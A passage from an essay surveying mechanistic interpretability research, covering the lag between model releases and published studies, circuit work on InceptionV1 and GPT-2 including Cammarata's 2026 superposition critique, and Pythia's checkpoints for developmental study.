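| Gringras and Salahshoor | ECI points between the model tested and the best public model at the time of testing | 12,668 papers, January 2022 to April 2026 | Median of 10.45 points, growing by 4.07 a year |
| Bin Tareaf and colleagues | Quarters from the release of the newest model family that a study names to the study's publication | 5,775 PubMed records, January 2023 to June 2026 | Mean rose from 1.33 to 6.08 quarters (4 to 18 months) |
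| Iacono | Days from the release of the newest model that a record names to the record's appearance | 40 hand-picked records, July 2025 to July 2026 | Median of 281 days |

At the recent pace of 14 points a year, 10.45 points is about nine months of progress. But the accuracy of that figure depends on knowing when researchers ran their tests, and only 18.4% of the full papers give a date. Gringras and Salahshoor estimated the rest. If an estimate is too late, it compares the model with a newer, stronger one, which inflates the gap. In the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with an ECI score, the median gap was only 3.52 points, or roughly three months.

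Part of the gap arises because researchers chose a weaker model when a stronger one from the same family was available, such as GPT-4o mini when GPT-4o was already out. Gringras and Salahshoor call this tier lag and separate it from temporal lag, where the tested model is older than the best one. Cost may explain some of these choices, but the audit did not cover the reasons.

The medical figures are more informative about the causes of the lag. Once a developer stops adding to a model family, the family ages by a quarter every quarter, so the average lag grows even if researchers keep using the same mix of families. Bin Tareaf and colleagues calculated that the mean lag would have reached 10.92 quarters by mid-2026 if researchers had kept their 2023 mix. It reached 6.08, so the move to newer models prevented about 56% of the growth expected under that mix.

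The median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for the median preprint. The choice of model seems to explain most of this difference. 62% of the trials tested a discontinued family, meaning one that was getting no new releases, though its models may still have been in service. Among studies of families still in development, trials lagged no further than other designs. Only 22 trials fall into that group, so the comparison could have missed a moderate effect of slow research methods.

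The same could be true of research on internals. A 2025 paper about BERT doesn't imply that the analysis took seven years.

Iacono found a similar split between journal articles and preprints. The newest model was a median of 395 days old in 25 journal articles and 56 days old in 14 preprints. If the lead changes every seven weeks, it changes about eight times in 395 days and once in 56. In 35 of the 40 records, at least one model family tested had already been superseded, and only three records clearly included a rerun of any test on a successor. Iacono selected and coded the records alone, with an AI model's help in finding them, so the figures can't be generalized to all AI research. They do show that a paper can appear while its model is still new, at least as a preprint.

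None of this measures how long it takes to understand a model's internals. Researchers can publish a new model's exam scores within weeks of its release, which would reduce the lag to almost zero without bringing any milestone after the first tools closer.

The averages also include every paper, whereas the delay depends only on the first one to reach a milestone. If someone explains another behaviour of GPT-2 in 2026, the average age of the models in the literature goes up, but the delay to GPT-2's first explained behaviour doesn't change. The counts do show which models researchers worked on. When a recent model has not reached a milestone, neglect is a serious possibility, since many of the people who might have tried were working on older models.

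### Counting replacements during a study

Dividing the delay by the replacement interval gives the number of times the lead changes while researchers are still working on a model:

$$R = \frac{D}{I}$$

where $D$ is the delay and $I$ the interval. Eighteen months is about 78 weeks, so at seven weeks per change

$$R = \frac{78}{7} \approx 11$$

The estimate is only as accurate as the interval it uses, which has to come from the same years as the study. Readers can use Epoch AI's later table to check the estimate against the actual changes in the 18 months after a model's release.

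| Model | Release | Changes of lead in the next 18 months | Rise in the best ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 | 10.5 points |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 9 | 23.5 points |
| o1 | December 2024 | 11 | 19.8 points |

A rate of one change every seven weeks is right for o1 but more than twice too high for GPT-4, with no changes in the first year after its release. More changes don't necessarily leave a model further behind. There were fewer changes during Claude 3 Opus's 18 months than there were for o1, but Claude 3 Opus fell further behind the leader because reasoning models arrived during that time.

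The interval between lead changes has been fairly steady since GPT-4 lost the lead. In the same table, the six leads that began in 2024 lasted a median of 62 days and the seven that began in 2025 a median of 55, a small difference for so few leads. For a study carried out entirely within those years, dividing its length by seven or eight weeks gives a reasonable estimate of how many times the lead changed.

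Epoch AI's public index has no scores for models from before 2023, so there is no comparable figure for those years. Epoch AI's provisional estimates suggest that no earlier model led for as long as GPT-4, but it describes them as highly uncertain. Much of the research on internals is based on BERT and GPT-2, which both date from that period. Dividing the years researchers spent on them by seven weeks would mostly count replacements that never happened.

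## InceptionV1: twelve years of study of one image network

InceptionV1 is an image-recognition network that Google published in September 2014. It sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, about a hundred of which are dog breeds. Other image networks surpassed it within two years, but researchers kept studying its internals, and few networks have received as much study per neuron. Its history gives some idea of how much people can learn about a model by studying it long after it is obsolete.

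InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies each neuron's small grid of weights at every position in the image. A single curve detector therefore covers the whole image. If we count each neuron once rather than once per position, the network has around 10,000 neurons, which a group of people could work through.

### Pictures of what a neuron responds to

On 7 November 2017, *Feature Visualization* (2017) introduced a practical way to generate a picture of what a neuron in this network detects. The method starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to make the neuron more active:

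$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta \, \nabla_x\, a(x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the image after $t$ adjustments and $a(x_t)$ is the neuron's activation on it. The gradient $\nabla_x a$ gives the change to each pixel that would raise the activation fastest, and $\eta$ sets the size of each adjustment. If the neuron responds to curves, curves gradually appear in the image. Photographs are weaker evidence of what a neuron responds to, because a neuron that is active on pictures of dogs on lawns might be responding to the grass.

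The 2017 article came with pictures for every neuron type in the network. Google's DeepDream program had applied the same idea to whole layers in 2015. But a picture only suggests what a neuron detects and doesn't show how the network computes it.

### The curve circuit, step by step

In 2018, Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, began trying to explain neurons through their weights. From March 2020, he and others published their results in the Circuits thread, a series of short articles in the online journal Distill. In the opening essay, *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that networks consist of understandable features, which weights join into circuits. Their main example was a family of neurons in an early layer called mixed3b. These neurons respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each responds most strongly to a different orientation, and together they cover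 all orientations.

*Curve Detectors*, a longer study from June 2020, explains the choice. Most researchers accepted that networks detect edges, but they disagreed about whether neurons detect things like eyes or cars. Curves are only slightly more complex than edges, and artificial ones are easy to draw.

The network builds a curve detector in stages:

1. Neurons in the first layer respond to edges, where brightness or colour changes in a particular direction.
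2. Later neurons combine these into line detectors and rough, early curve detectors.
3. A full curve detector takes input from the early ones through a 5×5 grid of weights, one for each nearby position. For early detectors with the same orientation, the weights are positive along the path of the curve, and slightly negative or zero elsewhere.
4. For early detectors with the opposite orientation, the weights along the path are negative, so a curve that bends the other way suppresses the neuron.
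5. The next layer combines curve detectors into detectors for more complex shapes, such as circles and spirals.

As a formula, leaving aside some details of the layer, the activation at position $(x, y)$ is

$$a(x,y) = \max\Big(0,\; b + \sum_{j}\sum_{u=-2}^{2}\sum_{v=-2}^{2} w_j(u,v)\, a_j(x+u,\, y+v)\Big)$$

where $a_j$ is the activation of early neuron $j$, $w_j$ is its grid of weights and $b$ is a constant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the path crosses five positions, that the weights on it are +0.6 for matching early detectors and −0.6 for opposing ones, and that $b = -1$. An arch that activates the matching detectors at all five positions, each at strength 1, gives 5 × 0.6 − 1 = 2. A fragment that covers two positions gives only 0.2. A curve that activates opposing detectors at two positions gives −2.2, which the formula turns into 0.

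The pattern of weights rotates with the preferred orientation, so anyone who understands one of these neurons understands most of the family.

Olah and colleagues tested the account in several ways. Images generated to activate these neurons show curves, and the photographs that activate them most contain curves at the expected angle. Artificial curves also activate them, while straight lines and sharp corners have little effect. When the researchers rotated a photograph, the neurons in the family became active in turn. The later neurons that use their output mostly detect things with curves in them.

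The researchers also rebuilt the detectors by hand. They wrote a short Python program that set the weights of hundreds of artificial neurons over five layers, following their explanation and copying none of the trained values. *Curve Circuits* (30 January 2021) compares the two sets of neurons on artificial curves and shows that the hand-made ones approximate the trained ones across a range of radii and orientations. This is a much fuller version of the rewriting test than Redwood Research's substitution in the parentheses model.

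The account still has gaps. Olah and colleagues did not understand the role of many small weights in the trained detectors, and the tests couldn't rule out a rare second stimulus that also activates the neurons.

### Dog heads, cat faces and the end of the thread

A circuit for dogs' heads comes closer to explaining the network's behaviour than curve detection, which isn't visible in its answers. Over three layers, the network has separate pathways for heads facing left and right, and each inhibits the other. Later neurons respond to heads facing either way. In mid-2020 the researchers reported that when they removed a detector for right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified animals that faced right.

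Later layers were harder, because the approach works best when each neuron has one meaning. Neuron 4e:55 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues denied that these images had "some subtle shared feature". If one neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships.

Olah and colleagues thought they had found why some neurons respond to unrelated things. In a layer called mixed4c, one neuron detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer seemed to have no pure car detector, and the car signal went to several neurons that mainly detected dogs. The researchers called this superposition.

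The thread's ninth and last article came out in April 2021. An overview from a year earlier comes closest to a tally of progress. It sorted all the neurons in the first five layers into groups. According to Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, a newsletter item on the overview, those layers run from raw pixels to boundaries and basic shapes. They contain 1,056 neurons, roughly a tenth of the network. In the rest of the network, the thread described individual neurons and circuits but no complete layer. Even a tenth overstates how much was understood, since putting a neuron in a group takes far less evidence than the thread gathered on the curve detectors.

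Progress stopped partly because the work was difficult and partly because Olah left OpenAI for Anthropic, where he turned to language models. InceptionV1 got much less attention until 2024, when new work applied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to its early layers. The SAEs split some polysemantic neurons into features with clearer meanings, as researchers would expect if superposition had mixed those features together.

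### Cammarata's reanalysis

In October 2026, one of the people who had proposed superposition rejected it. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay dated 15 October, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. Nick Cammarata now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and he labels the essay a working hypothesis. (It also makes large claims about language models, which are a separate matter.)

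He starts with neuron 4e:55. In an account quoted by the newsletter thezvi, he opened a grid of images he had seen hundreds of times and, for once, spent a few seconds asking what single thing they might show. He decided it was a V shape. A cat's face narrows to a point, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes reduce its activation. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* says it responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

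Cammarata counts more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that each detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. To his knowledge, nobody had noticed them before. A neuron for objects that tilt to the left, for example, would seem to respond to an unrelated mix of cars and dogs if someone labeled it by category. When Cammarata is stuck on a neuron, he asks himself how he would describe it without using groups of nouns.

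Cammarata also disputes the car circuit. If the network stored the car signal among dog neurons, later neurons should recover it by reading that combination, and he says none of them do. He says he never saw another such circuit and knows of no other published example. His claim about the car circuit is probably the easiest of his claims about the original network to check, because the weights are public.

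The retrained networks are stronger evidence. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata trained versions with the same size and training data, but with architectural improvements that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99 to 100% of the last-layer neurons in these versions are easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had made the original hard to interpret, the retrained versions should have been about as hard, because they are the same size.

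He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, and became more specialised as the networks grew. Superposition would predict more neurons that respond to unrelated subjects in the small networks, but he didn't find them. The original architecture still produces messy late layers when he retrains it. But when he followed its least legible neurons through training, they were picking up related subjects rather than arbitrary ones.

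### Objections to the V-shape reading

The percentage judged "easily interpretable" depends on how strict the judge is. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, objects in IBTimes UK that Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of the examples still look polysemantic to him.

A person who looks for long enough can find something common to almost any set of images. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic commentary, imagines a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, warships and insulin, then suggests that all of these are manufactured in Italy. Because that label was chosen to fit the examples, it deserves confidence only if it also predicts new cases, for instance that the neuron responds to Italian shoes and not to Japanese sports cars. Similarly, the pool tables and snail shells are much stronger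 evidence if Cammarata predicted them than if he found them among images he had already sorted by the neuron's response.

The 2020 essay also contains contrary evidence. The images that Olah and colleagues generated for 4e:55 show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Generating an image for a pure V detector shouldn't add whiskers or fur. *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, on the news aggregator HeadTopics, reports that Cammarata revised his essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does detect cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. This more modest claim fits the generated images better. Under the revised claim, the disagreement is partly about the word "unrelated", since cats and cars may have similar shapes even though they are unrelated as objects.

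The tests that worked for curve detectors could further narrow down what the neuron detects. Researchers could show the network V shapes without fur or metal, then cats and cars from angles that hide the V. They could also try to set the neuron's weights by hand.

According to Hindustan Times, Nanda also worries that partial accounts of neurons can't guarantee a complete picture, because a neuron for pointed objects could do something quite different in combination with another neuron. This objection would apply even if the label were right. HeadTopics notes that Cammarata's essay has not been peer reviewed either.

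### The milestones, dated

The delays below run from the network's publication in September 2014. Counting from the first downloadable copy of the trained weights might shorten them slightly.

| Milestone | Date | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| First tools | November 2017 (2015 if DeepDream counts) | Just over 3 years (under 1½) |
| First explained behaviour | Mid-2020, dog-head circuit | Just under 6 years |
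| Catalogue of parts | Not reached; about a tenth of neurons sorted by April 2021 | More than 12 years |
| Whole-model account | Not reached | More than 12 years |

Under a stricter standard, the first explained behaviour might date to January 2021, when the hand-built curve detectors appeared in full, 6 years and 4 months after the network's release. With either date, more than half of the delay had passed before Olah began studying the weights in 2018, and the work itself took two or three years.

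Cammarata describes his retrained version of InceptionV1 as the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands. If others confirm this, his work could come close to a catalogue of parts, but for a network with different weights and an improved architecture. That milestone has not been reached for the original network, which Google released in 2014.

### What was easier than in a language model

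InceptionV1 is small. GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, has 307,200 neurons according to Hindustan Times, about 30 times as many.

Images are also easier to experiment on than text. Feature visualization turns noise into a picture by changing pixels in tiny steps, but text consists of separate tokens, so a program can't change one word gradually into another. It's also much harder to write a thousand sentences that differ only in a quality such as irony than to draw a thousand curves that differ only in angle.

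InceptionV1's connections are also simpler than a transformer's. Each weight always links the same two neurons at the same relative positions, so researchers could read the curve circuit directly from the grid. In a transformer, the positions that attention links change with the text. InceptionV1 also gives only one label per image, while a language model produces its answer one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the next input.

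Research on early vision in InceptionV1 also drew on neuroscience. Neuroscientists had long studied how animals' visual systems respond to edges and curves, and several of the tests for curve detectors come from their field.

Olah and colleagues hoped that the same features and circuits would form in different networks, so that researchers could apply what they learned from one network to others. Otherwise, they wrote, people would have to focus on a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year". They had seen curve detectors in other image networks, including AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet, but they called this evidence anecdotal.

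## GPT-2: what was learned between 2019 and 2026

Researchers kept studying GPT-2's internals long after better models had replaced it, much as they did with the image network InceptionV1. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes during 2019 and held back the larger ones at first because it feared misuse. GPT-2 small, with 124 million weights, came out in February, and GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion, in November. OpenAI announced the much stronger GPT-3 the following year but never published its weights. Anyone could download GPT-2, and the small version runs on an ordinary laptop.

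### The main findings in order

The last column counts from the release of the size that the researchers studied.

| Date | Size | Method | Result | Years since release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | XL | Logit lens: convert the residual stream after each layer into token probabilities, as if that layer were the last | The final answer often takes the lead well before the last layer | 0.8 |
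| February 2022 | XL | Fact localisation: scramble the subject of a factual statement, then restore activations a few at a time | Feed-forward layers in the middle of the network matter most for recalling the fact | 2.3 |
| November 2022 | Small | Patching and ablating attention heads | A 26-head circuit that chooses between two names | 3.7 |
| April 2023 | Small | Patching, on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17…" | A "greater-than" circuit that favours later years and keeps about 90% of the model's performance | 4.2 |
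| May 2023 | XL | GPT-4 describes each neuron and scores the description | Descriptions of all 307,200 neurons, most of them poor | 3.5 |
| October 2023 | Small | Analysis of a single head on ordinary text | "Copy suppression", which accounts for about 77% of the head's effect | 4.6 |
| March 2024 | Small | Sparse autoencoders on the output of all 144 heads | At least 90% of heads seem to have several unrelated jobs | 5.1 |
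| October 2026 | XL | Inspection of 500 random neurons with AI tools | About 70% have one main meaning | 6.9 |

A pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, introduced the logit lens. Meng, Bau and colleagues did the work on facts, and Hanna, Liu and Variengien found the greater-than circuit. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues identified copy suppression, and Krzyzanowski, Kissane and colleagues inspected all the attention heads. Arthur Conmy worked on three of these studies and Alexandre Variengien on two. The gaps between the dates may therefore be partly due to the small number of researchers, as well as the difficulty of the work.

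### How the indirect-object circuit works

The 2022 circuit is still the usual example of an explained behaviour in a language model. Neel Nanda, in *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, called it "maybe the third example of a well understood circuit in a real model". It completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". One simple algorithm for this has three steps:

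1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs twice.
3. Output the name that is left.

Wang and colleagues generated 100,000 such sentences from 15 templates. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of them. The right name's average probability was only 49%, because many other words could come next.

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. The circuit uses 26 of these 144 heads, in seven classes.

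| Class | Heads | Job in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", find the first one and record its position |
| Induction heads | 4 | Also find the first "John", using what the previous-token heads recorded |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Bring to the end of the sentence a signal to avoid "John" (S stands for subject) |
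| Name movers | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and raise its score |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to the same name and lower its score |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over if the name movers stop working |

Wang and colleagues found the circuit by working backwards from the output. Their method, path patching, is a more precise form of activation patching. They ran each sentence a second time with three unrelated names and recorded one head's activation. They then inserted that activation into the original run only along a chosen route, such as the direct route from the head to the output. If the score for "Mary" fell relative to "John", the head was sending useful information along that route.

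Three heads had a large positive effect on the output: 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the first number is the layer and the second the head, both counted from zero). On average they gave 59% of their attention to the right name. To check that these heads copy whatever name they attend to, the researchers calculated what each would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five candidates more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

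Working backward, Wang and colleagues next investigated why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John". They found that four heads in layers 7 and 8 control this. These heads attend from the end of the sentence mainly to the second "John", and they pass on which name to avoid and where it first occurred. To separate the two signals, the researchers constructed inputs that reversed one but not the other. Both mattered, but the position mattered more.

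The position comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. When the researchers patched in these heads' outputs from sentences with altered positions, the score dropped at least 88% as much as it did when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the repeated name but not its position produced less than 8% of that drop. So GPT-2 mostly handles the repetition by passing along where the repeated name appears, which few people would have guessed from the three-step algorithm.

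Then Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, and the logit difference fell by only 5% because eight other heads had taken over. Four closely resembled name movers, but the other four had behaved differently before the ablation. Two of those, for example, had been copying both names equally. The researchers suspect that this redundancy comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network, but they didn't test that.

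### What the circuit leaves out

The circuit fails the hardest completeness test, and deciding which heads belong to it is partly a matter of judgement. In an earlier abstract, for example, Wang and colleagues counted 28 heads.

A larger omission is the feed-forward layers, which the researchers left running throughout. All 26 components of the circuit are attention heads. Ablating the feed-forward layers one at a time did little damage, except for the first, but ablating all of them after the first left the model unable to do the task. Those later layers therefore contribute something necessary that the circuit leaves out. Wang and colleagues also skipped some checks on the duplicate-token and induction heads for lack of time, and they didn't work out how an induction head, which normally helps continue a repeated sequence, supplies a position in this task.

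Even GPT-2 medium, the next size up, seemed to work differently. It also had a few heads that directly affected the answer, but some of them didn't attend to either name.

### How later tests changed the account

The negative name movers puzzled Wang and colleagues because these heads lower the score of the correct answer. They guessed that the heads help the model hedge its predictions. In October 2023, McDougall and colleagues studied one of them, head 10.7, on ordinary text and found that it lowers the score of a word if earlier layers already predict that word and the text already contains it. This copy suppression stops the model from repeating words too readily. The 2022 description of the head was correct for the Mary-and-John sentences but much too narrow, since names are just one case of the words it suppresses.

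The list of the circuit's components has held up better than the three-step description of what they compute. The three-step algorithm fails when both names occur twice, because step 2 discards both and step 3 has nothing to output. Yet GPT-2 still preferred the right name about 77% of the time when Wang and colleagues added a sentence about Mary. In 2024, Nainani and colleagues tested the circuit on variants of this kind and found that it still worked, using the same heads with some extra connections between them.

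The success rate depends on the test. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which examines the sentences that GPT-2 small gets wrong, reports an accuracy of 79.7%, far below 99.3%. A different scoring rule might explain the gap, because it is much easier for the model to rank "Mary" above "John" than above every other word. Miller and colleagues found that the choice of ablation also affects test results for this circuit.

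He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, set out to find the smallest group of heads that carries the answer. As in other interchange tests, they replaced the activations of a set of heads $S$ with those from a second sentence and recorded the success rate $\mu_S$. The size of the circuit is then

$$M_\tau = \min\{\,|S| : \mu_S > \tau\,\}$$

where $\tau$ is the success rate required. They tried all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads on 2,048 pairs of sentences.

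In GPT-2 small, three heads were enough, but no single head or pair was. He and colleagues also tested five models that differed from one another only in their random seed. In each of these, exactly one pair was enough. All six models were between 98.9% and 99.8% accurate, so their accuracy did not reveal the difference. When the threshold was raised to 95%, some of the five needed three heads, and the count for one model went from two to three and back during the second half of training.

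The three-head result doesn't replace the 26-head account, because swapping in an activation that already contains the chosen name skips the step of choosing it, and most of the 26 heads either help choose the name or act as backups. But the result suggests that some details of GPT-2 small's circuit are accidents of one training run. Individual neurons also vary between runs. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* compares neuron activations over 100 million tokens in five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds, and finds that only 1 to 5% of neurons consistently activate on the same inputs in different models.

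### A description for every neuron

The circuit took a team of researchers and covered one kind of sentence. In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, went for breadth. They had GPT-4 describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL and then grade its own descriptions, in three steps:

1. They ran 60,000 short excerpts through GPT-2 XL and showed GPT-4 the five on which a neuron was most active. GPT-4 wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to.
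2. GPT-4 then saw the description without the real activations, and estimated how active the neuron would be at each token of some excerpts.
3. A program compared the estimates with the real values.

The score is essentially the correlation between the two:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - \bar s)(a_t - \bar a)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar s)^2 \, \sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}}$$

where $s_t$ is the estimate for token $t$, $a_t$ is the real activation, and $\bar s$ and $\bar a$ are their averages.

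For example, an invented neuron has the description "fruit", and a five-token excerpt contains "apple" and "violin". GPT-4 estimates an activation of 10 for "apple" and 0 for every other token. If the real activations are 8 for "apple", 2 for "violin" and 0 elsewhere, the score is 0.97. If the activation for "violin" is 6 instead, the score falls to 0.75 because the description, though still right about fruit, misses a second strong response.

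Most descriptions did much worse than either. OpenAI's announcement of the same title reports that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons (about 0.3%) had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, and that the vast majority scored poorly. Cammarata now quotes 1.7% as the project's "most generous measure", which is about 5,200 neurons and corresponds to a score above 0.7.

A low score could mean that the neuron was hard to describe or that the description was poor. GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did, and scores improved when it looked for counterexamples and revised its first attempt. OpenAI also pointed out that the method describes only what activates a neuron, not what the neuron then does. A neuron that activates on full stops might help the model predict a capital letter or count sentences, and the same description would fit both.

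Even the descriptions of the highest-scoring 0.6% of neurons did badly in an independent audit, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). The first test was whether a neuron was active on all the texts that its description covered, and on no others. The second was whether changing the neuron's value affected the model's behaviour as the description implied. For example, if a neuron supposedly represents years, giving it the value it had for a different year should change the model's behaviour accordingly.

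### From 1.7% to 70%

Three and a half years later, Cammarata returned to the same model, GPT-2 XL. According to Hindustan Times, he inspected a random sample of 500 neurons with the help of current AI tools and estimates that about 70% of them, or 350, have just one main meaning. At the 2023 rate, eight or nine neurons in a sample that size would have passed.

GPT-2's weights haven't changed since 2019, so the difference between the two percentages comes entirely from the method. Better tools probably account for some of it, but the percentages also measure different things.

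The 2023 figure is the share of neurons for which GPT-4 wrote a description good enough to predict activations token by token. The 2026 figure is the share that someone who has studied the neurons judged to do mainly one thing. A neuron can easily count toward the 2026 figure but not the 2023 one, because its one meaning may be hard to put into a short phrase, or because the phrase may be right about the topic but not help predict which words in a sentence will activate the neuron most.

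In a note on similar audits of newer models, Cammarata explains that the share of single-meaning neurons depends on how many of a neuron's weaker responses one counts. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. A judge could call that one meaning with offshoots or several meanings. With a correlation, the judge doesn't have to make that choice, because every response in the excerpts affects the score.

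Another difference is whether the description may refer to the next word. Some of the *Titanic* neuron's apparently unrelated activity occurs just before the word "boat", which a tool that examined only the preceding text had missed. Allowing descriptions to include predictions will make more neurons look coherent, and this is justified if the predictions hold up.

The essay's most quoted comparison puts 1.7% for GPT-2 XL beside roughly 90% for Qwen3-32B, a much newer model, and thezvi objects that this isn't a comparison of like with like. Comparing 1.7% with 70% at least keeps the model the same, but the change of standard remains. Sampling error is a minor issue by comparison. For a random sample of 500, it is about 4 percentage points either way:

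$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{500}} \approx 0.04$$

Changing the judge's standard, which Nanda already considers too loose, could move the figure much further. IBTimes UK reports that a technical companion paper is still to come. Someone could easily make a fair comparison by running the 500 new descriptions through the 2023 scoring procedure. If most of them scored above 0.7, that would be a real increase from 1.7% in 2023. Until then, the audit is decent evidence that GPT-4 failed in 2023 more because of its descriptions than because of the neurons, and weaker evidence that people now understand 70% of the neurons.

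### New mechanisms in an old model

Researchers are still finding things in GPT-2 small that nobody had described. One recent method gets around a difficulty with reading attention heads directly from their weights. A head computes a score $s_j$ for each earlier token $j$ and converts it into a share of attention:

$$A_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

The denominator in the attention formula sums over all the tokens so far, so each word's effect depends on every other word. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) shows that in some heads, whose attention is spread widely and depends little on content, the denominator stays close to its average. Researchers can therefore measure it on a sample text and treat it as a constant. Each word then makes a fixed contribution, and the contributions from several heads add up to a simple summary of the surrounding text.

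Using this approximation, the researchers found first-layer neurons in the smallest GPT-2 that respond to the general character of a passage, including one that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. They found these neurons more than six and a half years after the model's release.

Other work from the past year covers more general behaviour. Many attention heads in language models give a large share of their attention to the first token of a text, even when it contains little useful information. Researchers call such a token an attention sink, and *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the effect to a circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2* (2025) examines how different layers handle the sentiment of single words and of their context. GPT-2 is also convenient for testing new interpretability tools. For Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing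 for a simple mechanism*, researchers trained GPT-2 small's cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to several later layers.

Researchers have also used older circuits as test cases. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) compares GPT-2 small with DistilGPT-2, a six-layer model that Hugging Face trained to imitate it. Parts of the greater-than circuit reappear in the smaller model. Two early heads that encode the starting year have nearly as much effect in DistilGPT-2 as in GPT-2 (0.52 and 0.47 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.61 and 0.56). DistilGPT-2's head 4.1 seems to replace GPT-2's head 9.1, though the match is uneven. For the year 1804, both heads give 87% of their attention to the last two digits, but for 1505, DistilGPT-2's head gives them 23% and GPT-2's gives them 9%.

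The name movers did not carry over in the same way. The researchers paired five of GPT-2's name-moving heads with the most similar heads in DistilGPT-2. One pair produced no usable score, and in the other four the smaller model's head preserved none of the original's effect.

### The delay to each milestone

Two of the dates depend on how strictly one reads the milestone.

| Milestone | Date | Delay |
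|---|---|---|
| First tools | August 2020, logit lens | 18 months for GPT-2 small, 10 months for XL |
| First explained behaviour | November 2022, indirect-object circuit | 3 years 8 months for small |
| Catalogue of parts | Not reached | More than 7½ years for small, nearly 7 or more for XL |
| Whole-model account | Not reached | The same |

Programs for displaying GPT-2's attention patterns existed in 2019, and counting them would cut the first delay to a few months. The delay would be five years if only sparse autoencoders counted, lasting from the release of GPT-2 small until early 2024.

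The first explained behaviour could also be dated earlier, to April 2020, when Vig and colleagues used interventions to trace gender bias in GPT-2's predictions to a small share of its heads and neurons. This was 14 months after the first release. They showed where the effect was concentrated, but not how the components produce it step by step. The 2022 work on facts in GPT-2 XL falls between locating a behaviour and explaining its mechanism. The indirect-object circuit is the safest choice because researchers identified both the components involved and how they produce the behaviour.

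The catalogue of parts is still far from complete under any definition. Every head in GPT-2 small and every neuron in GPT-2 XL has had some kind of description since March 2024, but most of the neuron descriptions failed their own test, and most of the heads seem to do more than a single description covers. The account of head 10.7, among the most thorough for any one component, leaves about 23% of the head's effect unexplained. Cammarata's audit is more encouraging, but it covers only 500 neurons, or 0.16% of those in GPT-2 XL.

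## Pythia and Llama: models studied soon after release

Researchers studying GPT-2 had to invent most of their methods. By 2023 they could try those methods on a new model as soon as its weights were released. Two families of open-weight models came out early that year. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built Pythia for people who study language models, and Meta built Llama as a capable general-purpose family. Meta released only Llama's finished weights, while EleutherAI also released Pythia's training text and copies of each model saved throughout training. Comparing the two gives a rough idea of how much that extra access helps researchers.

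### What Pythia's design permits

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, describe 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights. EleutherAI trained each size twice, once on a public collection of English text called the Pile and once on a version without near-duplicates. Within each set, every model read the same text in the same order. Training took 143,000 steps, and at each step the program adjusted the weights after a batch of about 2.1 million tokens. After $t$ steps a model has therefore seen

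$$n(t) = 2{,}097{,}152 \times t$$

tokens, or about 300 billion by the end. EleutherAI saved 154 checkpoints of each model: one before training, ten during the first 512 steps, and one every 1,000 steps.

Researchers who can detect a mechanism in the finished model can run the same test on every checkpoint to see when the mechanism appears. Large and small models have been trained on the same text by step 1,000, so the text can't explain a difference between them at that point. Researchers can also look up the text used between two checkpoints, or change it. Biderman and colleagues retrained some models with mostly feminine pronouns in the last 7% or 21% of the training text, which reduced gender bias on a targeted benchmark. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, argues that work of this kind could let developers intervene while an unwanted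 mechanism is still forming.

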